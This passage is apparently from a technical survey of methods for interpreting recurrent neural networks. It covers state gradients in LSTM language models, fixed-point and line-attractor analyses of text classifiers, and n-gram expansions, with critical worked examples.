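| First input | Slope | Slope × first input | Slope × second input | Bias term | State | Effect against an input of 0 |
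|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.00 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −0.5 | −0.55 | 3 | 1 | 3.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 3.45 | 0.45 |

The terms in every row add up exactly to the unit's value, but an input's share can still be a poor guide to the effect of removing that input. An input of 2 has a share of −1, even though replacing it with 0 would not change the unit's value. This happens because the calculation extends the local slope all the way to zero, across a boundary where it no longer applies, and the bias term absorbs the error. The share also jumps at that boundary. Inputs of 1.1 and 0.9 give the unit the same value, but their shares are −0.55 and 0.45. The unit's value stays continuous because the share and the bias term jump by opposite amounts at the boundary.

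Baraniuk and colleagues interpret the slope as a template. For one output, the products of slopes and inputs add up to the inner product of the input sequence with the template. Among inputs of a given norm, this is largest for the one with the same shape as the template. Engineers call this operation matched filtering. A ReLU classifier thus scores each class by how well the sequence matches that class's template, plus a constant. Unlike in an ordinary matched filter, the template depends on the input. In the example, the nearly identical sequences (1.1, 3) and (0.9, 3) have the templates (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1).

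The regions multiply as the sequence gets longer, because each step can cut the existing ones again. Baraniuk and colleagues describe this as the network building up its partition through time. In the example, the first step divides the inputs at 0 and at 1, and the second step divides each of the resulting strips further. A network with 64 units that reads 100 elements has 6,400 such switches. Which units are on at a given step also depends on earlier inputs, so a term in this sum can change with any input up to step $t$. In an ISAN, a term depends only on its character and the later ones, and in a linear reservoir it depends only on the input's value and age.

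The same algebra shows how a random starting state affects training. If the network starts from a state $h_0$ other than zero, the sum gains a term $A h_0$, where $A = Q_t W \cdots Q_1 W$. Suppose the entries of $h_0$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, small enough that no unit switches. For a squared-error loss on the state, this adds $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $A$ to the expected loss. Training with a random starting state therefore penalises large products of recurrent Jacobians, which cause exploding gradients. Baraniuk and colleagues prove that a random starting state amounts to an explicit penalty of this kind. In their experiments on several datasets of different types, it brought simple recurrent networks close to the best published results. These results support the analysis as a tool for training, but they don't show that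 a template predicts how a network reacts to an altered input. The example above is a counterexample for changes that cross a boundary.

If the units have a curved activation function such as tanh, the state gradient is again only an approximation, because the function is not linear over any interval.

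## Gradients of the state measured in trained networks

Anyone with a trained LSTM can compute its state gradients on real text. Researchers began doing this for language models in 2017 and 2018, using networks with one or two layers trained on about 900,000 words. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the choices of method, especially how to average thousands of gradients, matter for any recurrent network.

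### From single gradients to an average

Verwimp and colleagues trained their one-layer LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. For a chosen delay $\tau$, they compute $G_{t,t-\tau}$, the gradient of the cell state at step $t$ with respect to the embedding of the word $\tau$ steps earlier. If the network has just read "the cat lies on the mat", delay 0 refers to "mat" and delay 1 to the second "the". With 256 cells and 64 numbers per embedding, this is a $256 \times 64$ matrix. They then average over all $N$ positions in a validation text and decompose the result:

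$$\bar G_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t G_{t,t-\tau} = U \Sigma V^{\top}.$$

Verwimp and colleagues regard the columns of $V$ with the largest gains $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ as the embedding directions that are best remembered. Their 2018 paper gives the matrix rows for the embedding, which would make the embedding directions the columns of $U$. The longer journal version, *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models* (Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, 2020), gives it rows for the state, which fits their interpretation of $V$.

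In the 2018 results, the gains fell steeply over about the first five words, and a trace remained after more than 20. The largest gain fell more slowly than the others. At a delay of 29 words, it made up 16% of the sum of all 64 gains, compared with the 1.6% it would have made up if all the gains were equal. Verwimp and colleagues describe this as a memory that becomes more selective with time. They trained a second model on fixed embeddings that word2vec had learned from 110 million words of the Wall Street Journal. In that model, the largest gain made up 50% of the sum at the same delay. They suggest that word2vec, which learns from a word's close neighbours, leaves out information that would be useful over longer distances.

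Averaging over one class of words at a time gives a largest gain for each class. These are the values at delay 0:

| Word class | Embeddings trained with the model | Pre-trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 1.95 | 0.96 |
| Nouns | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Verbs | 1.65 | 0.48 |
| Adjectives | 1.57 | 0.54 |
| Adverbs | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Conjunctions and prepositions | 1.44 | 0.54 |

They argue that the order in the first column makes linguistic sense because pronouns and nouns determine the form of the verb that follows, and nouns carry much of the meaning. But nouns come last in the second model, which predicts the same text only slightly worse, so this explanation is weak evidence about either model.

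### The units of the embedding

A gain measures the change in the state per unit of embedding, and that unit is arbitrary. Doubling all embeddings along one direction and halving the weights that read it leaves the network's computation unchanged but halves its gain for that direction. Verwimp and colleagues therefore rescale the gradients in the journal version. They centre the embeddings at zero, compute their covariance matrix over the vocabulary, factor it as $D D^{\top}$ and decompose $\bar G_\tau D$ instead of $\bar G_\tau$. A step of length 1 now means one standard deviation in every direction. The rescaled singular values stay the same under any invertible linear change of the embedding coordinates for which the weights compensate. The covariance counts every word in the vocabulary once, however rare.

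Several of the 2018 results changed. Without rescaling, the largest gain at delay 0 was 2.66 for embeddings trained with the model and 0.55 for pre-trained ones. With rescaling, the model with pre-trained embeddings had the larger gains, and its memory lasted longer and was less selective, the reverse of the earlier finding. Nouns and verbs now ranked first among the word classes, and pronouns ranked below adjectives. Rescaling may not fully explain these changes, because Verwimp and colleagues also increased the training sequences from 50 words to 200 and fixed a bug that put two end-of-sentence symbols after each sentence. The longer sequences at least affected prediction, since pre-trained embeddings lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 103.8 to 95.7 with them but had raised it with 50-word sequences.

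Other findings seem more reliable. Three networks that started from different random weights had nearly the same curves. In an untrained LSTM, the largest gain decays exponentially with the delay, and training makes the gains larger and the decay slower. For a simple recurrent network, the largest gain was below $10^{-10}$ at delays over 20 words. But that network had hardly learned the task, with a perplexity of 648, and a well-trained one might have larger gains.

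Verwimp and colleagues also tried the method on artificial data where they knew how long the network had to remember. A random token appears once, a different token then appears 15 times, and after one more random token the first returns 15 times. An LSTM with 50 cells learned this almost perfectly. Its gains for the single token dropped at multiples of 16 steps, rose as the token's return approached, and were small after 32 steps, when the network no longer needed the token. A classifier trained to identify the token from the cell state also failed from that point on. Here, then, large gains did coincide with stored information. But the timing is the same in every cycle, which probably makes the gradients at a given delay much more alike than in ordinary text.

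### Relative memory

The singular vectors of $\bar G_\tau$ have no names. To find out how well the state retains a particular property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, Verwimp and colleagues subtract the average embedding of plural nouns from that of singular nouns and scale the difference to length 1. Calling this vector $d$, they define its relative memory as

$$m = \frac{\lVert \bar G_\tau\, d \rVert}{\sigma_1} = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)^2 (v_i^{\top} d)^2}.$$

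It is 1 if $d$ is the direction with the largest gain, and 0 if a small change along $d$ has no average effect on the state. They checked beforehand that a linear classifier could distinguish the two kinds of noun by their embeddings, which it did with 87% accuracy. For common and proper nouns, the accuracy was 84%.

In the 2018 model with jointly trained embeddings, the singular–plural difference had slightly more relative memory than the common–proper difference at delay 0, but less at every other delay. The paper's conclusion nevertheless says that singular–plural was remembered better. In the 2020 results, common–proper had more relative memory than singular–plural at every delay. Those results also include a third property, whether a noun is a genitive such as "japan's", which had the highest relative memory at delay 0, almost 0.8. Its short-term importance is plausible because a genitive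 needs a noun phrase after it.

The differences between verb forms had lower relative memory than those between nouns, and the difference between "eats" and "eat" had the lowest. Verwimp and colleagues hypothesize that this is due to English word order, because the network needs the subject's number to predict the verb, but the verb's ending hardly helps it predict the object. The hypothesis could be tested on a language that puts the verb first.

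Since $\sigma_1$ shrinks as the delay grows, a constant relative memory means only that a property fades as fast as the best-retained direction. Relative memory can even rise while the state becomes less sensitive to the property.

A second measure, the cosine of the angle between $d$ and the space spanned by the five leading directions, avoids the division by $\sigma_1$. For the model with pre-trained embeddings, this cosine was about 0.4 at delays over 10 words. Verwimp and colleagues call that low, because the five directions covered 60 to 80% of "the original embedding space" at those delays. But those percentages are shares of the summed gains, and the five directions always span five of 64 dimensions. A random vector would have a cosine of about 0.28 with that space, so 0.4 is modest but above chance.

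### Cancellation in the average

If an input moves the state by +1 in one context and by −1 in another, its average gradient is zero even though it mattered both times. Consider a network with a single number as its state,

$$h_t = z_t\, h_{t-1} + x_t,$$

where $z_t$ is −1 if the current word is a negation and +1 otherwise. Every state gradient is then +1 or −1 at any delay, and the network never loses an input's effect. Now suppose that each word has a 10% chance of being a negation, independently of the others. The average gradient at delay $\tau$ is $0.8^{\tau}$, which is 0.33 after five words, 0.11 after ten and 0.01 after twenty. On a plot this looks like rapid forgetting with a faint trace at the end. The mean of the norms is 1 throughout.

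The norm of a mean can never exceed the mean of the norms, and for any embedding direction $v$ the gap has an exact form:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert G_{t,t-\tau}\, v \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar G_\tau\, v \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert (G_{t,t-\tau} - \bar G_\tau)\, v \rVert^2 .$$

The singular values of $\bar G_\tau$ describe the first term on the right. The second term is the part of the effect that changes with the context, and averaging the matrices removes it. Averaging $G^{\top} G$ instead of $G$ keeps both terms. The leading eigenvectors of that average are the embedding directions with the largest mean squared effect on the state. They are no longer paired with fixed directions in state space, which is reasonable if the direction of the effect differs between contexts.

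Verwimp and colleagues decompose the averaged matrix in both papers, so the steep fall over the first five words could reflect either forgetting or the growing variety of words between the input and the state. Averaging could also explain the selectivity. If most effects differ between contexts and cancel, the few that all contexts share will dominate the average, no matter how many directions the network retains in each context.

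Verwimp and colleagues' results on word frequency are especially open to this objection. In the journal version, they averaged the gradients over all occurrences of each word in the validation text. Among words that appear fewer than 10 times in the training text, 99% had a largest gain of at least 3. Among those that appear at least 500 times, 75% had a largest gain below 1. The influence of frequent words also decayed faster. In the fitted curves, the gain falls by a factor of $e$ in about 1.5 words for "the" and in 9 words for "congressional". They conclude that the network remembers words with much meaning better than function words.

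That may be true, but the number of occurrences also affects the average directly. If the varying part of the gradient is independent across occurrences, averaging over $n$ of them shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. This leaves a twentieth of it for a word that occurs 400 times in the validation text and all of it for a word that occurs once. Rare words would have larger gains even in a network that treated all words alike. Comparing the mean of the norms for each word would distinguish the two explanations.

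*Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (2026) measures gradients in LSTMs and GRUs trained on synthetic memory tasks. At six points during training, it uses a fixed batch of 64 sequences. For each sequence and delay, it computes the gradients of four projections of the final hidden state and averages the logarithms of their norms. Taking norms before averaging prevents gradients of opposite sign from cancelling, but the logarithm introduces a bias by giving great weight to very small values. For example, two gradients with norms 1 and 0.0001 have a mean norm of 0.5, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to a norm of 0.01. The study summarises each curve of average log norm against delay by its slope over the more recent half of the sequence, which leaves out the earliest inputs.

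### Average responses of single units

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, average the actual changes in the state instead of its gradients. Their program RNNVis describes each hidden unit by the words that move it most. They define the expected response to a word $w$ as

$$s(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, h_t - h_{t-1} \mid x_t = w \,\right]$$

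and estimate it by the mean change over all occurrences of the word. For an LSTM they use the cell state. They avoided gradients because those of intermediate states depend so strongly on the previous state. The expected response also needs no assumption that the change in the input is small, and since the network starts from zero, the changes at all steps add up to the final state.

However, the change at a step includes any change that would have happened without the word. In a network with $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, a word with input 0 that always arrives when the state is 2 has an expected response of −1, because the state decays from 2 to 1 even though the word adds nothing. A unit's list of words can therefore include some that only tend to follow the words that matter. Responses with opposite signs also cancel in this average.

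Ming and colleagues applied RNNVis to several models trained on the Penn Treebank. An LSTM with two layers of 600 cells responded similarly to "he" and "she" but quite differently to "for". When they grouped the units and words of a smaller LSTM by expected response, prepositions such as "with" and "by" fell into one group and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" into another, although nobody had trained the model on grammatical categories. The LSTM's responses were also weaker and sparser than those of a simple recurrent network, which they suggest may help it retain information for longer. This explanation is reasonable, but they compared the LSTM's cell state with the simple network's hidden state, and the two have different scales.

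One of their own examples shows how much an average can hide. They trained a GRU with 50 units to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. One group of units responded more strongly to "though" in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than in the same sentence with its two halves swapped. The display for this GRU also lacked obvious negative words such as "worst", which led them to discover that the training data contained three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, and the missing words appeared.

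Four people with a background in machine learning took part in interviews for the user study. After an introduction to RNNVis, each explored the GRUs from before and after the balancing and guessed which performed better. All four guessed correctly, which would happen one time in 16 by chance, and they said the program was useful and easy enough to follow. The study tested whether people can interpret the display. It did not compare RNNVis with another tool, and nobody changed a unit to see whether its list of words predicted the effects.

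### Gates and rank in recent measurements

Research on gradients in recurrent networks has since turned to how many directions they occupy. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studies the products of recurrent Jacobians that make up most of a state gradient. For a network with one gate $g_t$ that mixes new content with the old state,

$$h_t = g_t\, \phi_t + (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1}, \qquad \phi_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t),$$

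the recurrent Jacobian is

$$R_t = g_t D_t W + (1-g_t)\, I + (\phi_t - h_{t-1})\, \frac{\partial g_t}{\partial h_{t-1}},$$

where $D_t$ holds the slopes of $\phi$. The old state acts through the recurrent weights, through the part that the network keeps, and through the gate. The last of these terms changes sign when the new content goes from above the old state to below it, so it is a likely source of cancellation in averaged gradients. In Livi's simulations on several sequence tasks, gates concentrated the gradients in a few directions, at least as strongly as the widely used training algorithm Adam did. This agrees with the selectivity that Verwimp and colleagues reported.

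His account of how fast gradients fade is less convincing. For a gate with a constant value $\alpha$, he factors $\alpha$ out of each Jacobian and treats $\alpha^k$ as the main decay over $k$ steps, but the product of the remaining matrices can grow as fast as $\alpha^k$ shrinks. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no recurrent weights, the state keeps 90% of its value at each step, so 35% of a change is left after ten steps, whereas $\alpha^{10}$ is $10^{-10}$.

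In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) form the matrix $G$ from the first section by placing the state gradients for all inputs of a sequence side by side. They measure its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The stable rank is close to 1 if a single direction dominates and equals the ordinary rank if all nonzero gains are the same. The two-coordinate example from the first section has gains of 1.91 and 0.37, so its rank is 2 but its stable rank is only 1.04. Each matrix covers a single sequence, so differences between sequences can't cancel within it.

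Dobson and Ragni computed the stable rank for networks with 200 units over 100 steps. In untrained networks with ordinary random weights, it soon levelled off far below 200, and only the latest inputs had much effect. Orthogonal recurrent weights, which preserve the length of every vector, kept the sensitivities to early and late inputs (which Dobson and Ragni call contributions) similar. The stable rank still levelled off well below 200, so gradients can keep their size while becoming increasingly parallel.

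They also trained both kinds of network on the adding problem, in which a network reads a list of numbers and has to output the sum of the two marked ones. Neither kind learned it. In the ordinary network, sensitivity was steady for about the last ten inputs and rose sharply for earlier ones. Because training failed, these measurements may not apply to networks that train successfully.

Dobson and Ragni then built a network that moves each input along by one block of units per step, like the delay line of the previous section, but applies a nonlinear function at every move. Its stable rank grew in proportion to the number of inputs, and it solved the adding problem for sequences of 100 and 250 steps. They conclude that preserving rank governs how well recurrent networks perform. However, the adding problem doesn't require a high rank. Two ReLU units are enough, one that computes the larger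 of 0 and the number plus its marker minus 1, and one that adds up the results. The matrix $G$ of that network has rank at most 2. A high rank may still make the solution easier to find during training, as Dobson and Ragni also suggest, but their network uses eight units for every step of the sequence to achieve that rank.

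## Linear approximations around fixed points and other chosen states

The state gradients of a trained network vary from text to text because the recurrent Jacobian changes with the state and the input at every step. Linearising the update around one chosen state gives the same result for every text, since the same Jacobians are used throughout. The usual choice is a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged under constant input. The calculation is then as simple as for a linear reservoir. The approximation would be exact within a region of a piecewise-affine network, but in most networks it is accurate only near the chosen state.

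### Finding fixed points

Sussillo and Barak proposed the standard search method in 2013. It looks for states at which the update is slow. With an input of zero, the squared speed of a network with $N$ units is

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2 .$$

A program starts from a state the network visited on real data, keeps the weights constant and adjusts $h$ by gradient descent until $q$ is close to zero. Repeating this from hundreds of starting states gives a collection of points, some of which may be slow points, where the state drifts only slightly during an input of typical length. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted any point with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, so the typical change is less than 0.0001 per unit per step. Over 175 words, the average review length in one of their datasets, this adds up to less than 0.02 per unit.

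Let $R$ and $B$ be the recurrent and input Jacobians at the fixed point $h^*$ and an input of zero. For a state near $h^*$, the deviation $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ follows

$$\Delta h_t \approx R\,\Delta h_{t-1} + B\,x_t ,$$

so an input $x$ from $k$ steps ago contributes $R^k B\,x$ to the current state. This is the state gradient with the same $R$ at every step, multiplied by the input. The effects of different inputs simply add up.

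The eigenvectors of $R$ show which inputs last. If $R$ has a full set of them,

$$R^k B\,x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^{\top} B\,x\big),$$

where $\lambda_a$ are the eigenvalues, $r_a$ the right eigenvectors and $\ell_a$ the left eigenvectors, scaled so that $\ell_a^{\top} r_a = 1$. Each term is a mode. After 100 steps, a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps 37% of an input, and one with 0.9 keeps about 0.003%. The time constant of a mode, $1/\lvert \ln \lvert\lambda\rvert \rvert$, is the number of steps in which it shrinks by a factor of $e$. It is about 100 steps for 0.99 and 9.5 for 0.9.

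The left eigenvector selects the part of an input that enters a mode, and the right eigenvector is the direction in which the state holds it. The two can differ considerably. For example,

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has a mode that never decays, with right eigenvector (1, 0) and left eigenvector (1, 1). An input that adds (0, 1) to the state does not touch the first coordinate at all. But the state then moves to (0.5, 0.5), to (0.75, 0.25) and eventually to (1, 0), so the network keeps the whole input. An input that adds (1, −1) changes both coordinates and fades to nothing, because its product with the left eigenvector is zero.

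Mapping the lasting part of the state back to the inputs therefore requires the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ of each slow mode $a$. The corresponding direction in embedding space is $B^{\top}\ell_a$. If only one mode is slow, an old word with embedding $x$ leaves only the number $\ell_1^{\top} B\,x$, and the state holds little more than the sum of these numbers over all earlier words.

### A line of fixed points in sentiment classifiers

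Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this method on networks that read a review and classify it as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and update gate RNNs (UGRNNs) on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, they analysed the network that did best on validation data.

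The main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. Over 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance of its states, far fewer than before training. When the network was started from a randomly chosen state it had visited and given no further input, it almost came to rest within a few steps, so it spends most of its time near fixed points. The search found about 500 fixed points along a curve roughly parallel to the readout weights, so the position on the curve determines the predicted sentiment.

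At these points, the slowest mode had a time constant on the order of 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the others decayed faster. Maheswaranathan and colleagues then computed $\ell_1^{\top} B\,x$ for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, which they chose by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. All along the line, positive and negative words had values of opposite sign, and neutral words had values near zero. Positive and negative words thus push the state in opposite directions, and the state stays where they leave it. The network uses this line, known as a line attractor, to keep a running count of positive and negative words.

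They also compared the slowest mode's right eigenvector with the direction of the line. The overlap was much larger than for random directions. This comparison adds little, however. If a smooth curve $h^*(\theta)$ consists of fixed points, then $F(h^*(\theta), 0) = h^*(\theta)$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$R\,\frac{dh^*}{d\theta} = \frac{dh^*}{d\theta}.$$

The direction of the curve is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, whatever the network computes. The overlap confirms that the points form a fairly straight line. The result for left eigenvectors is stronger evidence because it depends on what the network has learned about words.

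The other architectures and datasets gave similar results. The clearest exception was the simple recurrent network on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues see a hint of a universal mechanism in this similarity, but a network gains little on these tasks by doing more than counting words. On IMDB, the bag-of-words classifier reached 88.5% accuracy, more than any of the four networks. On the Treebank, it came within about half a point of the best network. The gated networks clearly beat it only on Yelp, by about two points.

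To test the approximation, they predicted each state of the LSTM from its actual previous state, using the nearest fixed point. The error was around 10% of the length of the state vector. This figure needs a baseline, because if a word moves the state only a little, predicting no movement would also give a small error. Dividing by the length of the step instead would show how well the method predicts the effect of a word. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model that they trained directly was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. A linear network can therefore do the task, but this linearisation does not reproduce the LSTM's behaviour.

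### Modifier words

If the effects of words simply add up, "not" must have the same effect before "good" as before "bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo addressed this problem in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020). According to *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020), they found that contextual processing builds on the line attractor. A modifier word moves the state into an additional subspace, and the following words have a different effect while the state is there.

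A network with two numbers as its state shows how this can work. Let $s$ be the sentiment count and $m$ a marker for negation:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 - 2m_{t-1})\,v_t, \qquad m_t = n_t .$$

The input $v_t$ is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for "not", and $n_t$ is 1 for "not" and 0 otherwise. After "not good", the count is −1. The fixed points for an input of zero are all the states with $m = 0$, so they form a line, as in the sentiment classifiers. Linearising at any of them gives a count of +1 for "not good", because the input Jacobian's entry for the effect of $v_t$ on the count is +1 there, whereas it is −1 at $m = 1$.

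"Not" thus acts by changing $B$ for the next word. Seeing this requires linearising at the state right after "not". In this network, that state is not a fixed point, because the marker disappears one step later, so a search that returns only fixed points would miss it.

### More than two classes

Aitken and colleagues extended the analysis to tasks with several classes. They started with an artificial language that has one evidence word for each of $N$ classes and one neutral word. A phrase belongs to the class whose word occurs most often. With three classes, more than 97% of the variance of the states lay in two dimensions, one fewer than the $N$ needed for the obvious solution of one counter per class. The states filled an equilateral triangle whose corners lined up with the three readout vectors.

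Two dimensions are enough because the prediction depends only on the differences between the three class scores, and raising them all by the same amount doesn't change it. In general, the network needs to store $N - 1$ numbers for $N$ classes, and the fixed points form a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Networks trained on news articles and encyclopedia entries had less regular versions of these shapes. Two modes lasted for the length of an average document with three classes, and three did with four classes. These slow modes lay within the region of fixed points. Each word therefore has a lasting effect on two or three numbers in the state, compared with one in the sentiment classifiers. A word such as "football" pushed the state towards the "Sports" corner by about the same amount from anywhere in the triangle, so word order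 again had little influence.

When the classes are ordered, like star ratings from one to five, the fixed points lie in a plane, and two slow modes are enough for five classes. When a text can have several labels at once, such as several emotions, the region resembles a hypercube. Aitken and colleagues predicted these shapes from the training data alone. They counted how often each word occurs in each class and applied singular value decomposition to the resulting matrix, a technique called latent semantic analysis. The number of large singular values matched the number of dimensions in the network. The match also depends on the penalty on large weights during training, because a strong penalty can remove dimensions and a weak one can add some.

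### Intent detection

Some text classifiers have less orderly fixed points. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) studied networks that identify what a user wants from a query, such as adding a song to a playlist. On SNIPS, a dataset in which all intents are about equally common, the hidden states again stayed in a low-dimensional region. As the network read a sentence, its state moved from the starting state to an outer area specific to the sentence's intent and aligned with that intent's readout vector.

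The fixed points, however, differed from those in sentiment analysis and document classification. Their number and type depended on the network's parameters and on whether it was an LSTM or a GRU. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), an earlier version that covers only SNIPS, reports the same finding. Two networks that solve the same task can therefore need different fixed-point explanations, which is evidence against a universal mechanism.

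Some of the points were saddles, which attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. At a saddle, $R$ has at least one eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, so the formula $R^k B\,x$ predicts that the influence of an old input grows exponentially. In the network, this growth stops once the state leaves the neighbourhood of the saddle, so the formula is useful for a few steps at most.

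On ATIS, where some intents are much rarer than others, the clusters of states for the rare intents were less distinct. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues examined separately whether the states for an intent are distinct from those for other intents and whether the readout vector for that intent points towards them. They found four patterns in how these two properties combine, which they use to explain why the network does well on some intents and badly on others. If the states are distinct but the readout vector points elsewhere, mapping states back to inputs using sensitivities along that vector will miss words that the state represents.

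### How the choice of point can go wrong

The unit $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t)$ from the first section has three fixed points for an input of zero: −0.995, 0 and 0.995. The recurrent Jacobian is 3 at 0 and about 0.03 at the other two. If the state is 0.45 and the next input is zero, linearising at the nearest fixed point, 0, predicts a new state of 1.35, which is outside the range of the tanh. Linearising at 0.995 predicts 0.98, which is closer to the actual value of 0.87 even though that fixed point is farther from the state. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) identify the ambiguity over which point to use as a weakness of the standard method, which produces a collection of fixed points but no rule for assigning states to them.

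Large inputs cause a different error. If the state is 0.995 and the input is −4, the linearisation at 0.995 predicts that the state falls slightly, to 0.95, but it actually changes sign, to −0.77. The input Jacobian is close to zero at the fixed point, but an input of this size moves the unit to the steep part of the curve.

Eigenvalues near 1 are a more basic difficulty. The method's theoretical support is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a hyperbolic fixed point, meaning one where no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1. Every point on a perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue, so the theorem does not cover the modes that matter most for memory. Smith and colleagues mention this limitation and say that it has not seemed a major problem in practice, but it can be one in principle. The unit $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1})$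 has a fixed point at 0 with an eigenvalue of 1. If it starts at 0.5, the linearised version stays there forever, while the actual unit falls to 0.12 after 100 steps.

### Expanding around the zero state

Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, avoid the search for fixed points. They always expand around a previous state of zero, but they use the actual input as the expansion point for the input. Only the dependence on the state is then approximate:

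$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad g(x) = F(0, x), \qquad A(x) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(0, x).$$

For the simple recurrent network without biases, $g(x) = \tanh(Ux)$, and $A(x)$ is $W$ with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh at the corresponding entry of $Ux$.

If the network starts from zero, the state after the first word is exactly $g(x_1)$. Inserting this into the formula for the second step gives

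$$h_2 \approx g(x_2) + A(x_2)\,g(x_1).$$

The first term depends only on the second word. The other one is the bigram term, which depends on both words and their order. A third word adds a term of its own and multiplies the earlier ones by its matrix:

$$h_3 \approx g(x_3) + A(x_3)\,g(x_2) + A(x_3)A(x_2)\,g(x_1).$$

The state is thus a sum with one term for every n-gram, or sequence of $n$ consecutive words, that ends at the current position. In the negation example, the term for "good" adds 1 to the count and the term for the bigram "not good" subtracts 2, which gives the correct result of −1. The expansion around a fixed point and zero input could not give this result. The formula is exact in this example because the update for a given word is linear in the state.

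This update has the same form as the input-switched affine network's, except that here the network computes each word's matrix and bias from the word's embedding. The caveats about the terms of the input-switched affine network therefore also apply to this update.

Sun and Lu trained new models that consist only of these terms, using the formulas for $g$ and $A$ from the GRU or the LSTM. The table compares these models with ordinary networks on test data. Lower is better in the two perplexity rows.

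| Task | GRU | Terms only, GRU form | LSTM | Terms only, LSTM form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences, accuracy (%) | 84.9 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Sentiment of IMDB reviews, accuracy (%) | 87.2 | 89.6 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| News topics, accuracy (%) | 91.6 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Relations between nouns, F1 score | 62.2 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| Names of people, places and organisations, F1 score | 67.9 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
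| Language modelling, Penn Treebank, perplexity | 110.1 | 111.1 | 109.8 | 113.2 |
| Language modelling, Wikitext-103, perplexity | 113.3 | 115.2 | 112.4 | 112.6 |

The terms alone were enough for sentiment and came close in language modelling, but they did noticeably worse at classifying relations. The sum also matters, since models that used only the longest n-gram, which starts at the first word, performed at chance on IMDB. The version based on the simple recurrent network failed to train on IMDB and news topics.

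Sun and Lu trained these models from scratch, so the results show what a model of this form can learn, but not whether an ordinary GRU relies on the same terms. To examine that, they computed the terms from trained networks and multiplied them by the output weights to get a score for each n-gram. They scored 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives, alone and after "not". In GRUs and LSTMs, the bigram term generally had the opposite sign to the adjective's own term. Networks trained on labels with five degrees of sentiment initially handled the intensifier "very" much worse than "not", perhaps because "very" is less than half as common in the data. The pattern for "very" became visible after Sun and Lu trained terms-only models on the average over all positions instead of the last one.

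Sun and Lu also measured the error of the approximation for a single step from the actual previous state, again relative to the length of the state vector. With weak weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the average error was 26% for the simple network, 22% for the GRU and 47% for the LSTM. Stronger weight decay reduced these errors to 17%, 15% and 33%. An expansion around zero requires small states, and weight decay makes them smaller. They acknowledge that the errors accumulate and that the terms cannot fully replace the network.

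For the tanh unit above, after an input of 2 and ten steps without input, the expansion around zero gives a state of about 57,000, while the actual state is 0.995. Linearising instead around the fixed point that the unit has reached misses almost all of the input's effect, as in the first section.

### Training a network together with its approximation

Smith and colleagues let a second network choose the expansion points. For each step, this expansion network takes the current state and returns a point $e_t$. A separate linear system then makes one step, using the Jacobians of the recurrent network at that point:

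$$a_t - e_t = R(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + B(e_t)\,(x_t - x^*), \qquad e_t = E(a_{t-1}).$$

Here $a_t$ is the linear system's own state, and $x^*$ is a constant reference input, usually zero. Smith and colleagues call the linear system a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system because its coefficients change with the expansion point. They train all the parts together, with an objective that penalises task errors by either system, expansion points that are not fixed points of the recurrent network, and differences between $a_t$ and the recurrent network's state $h_t$.

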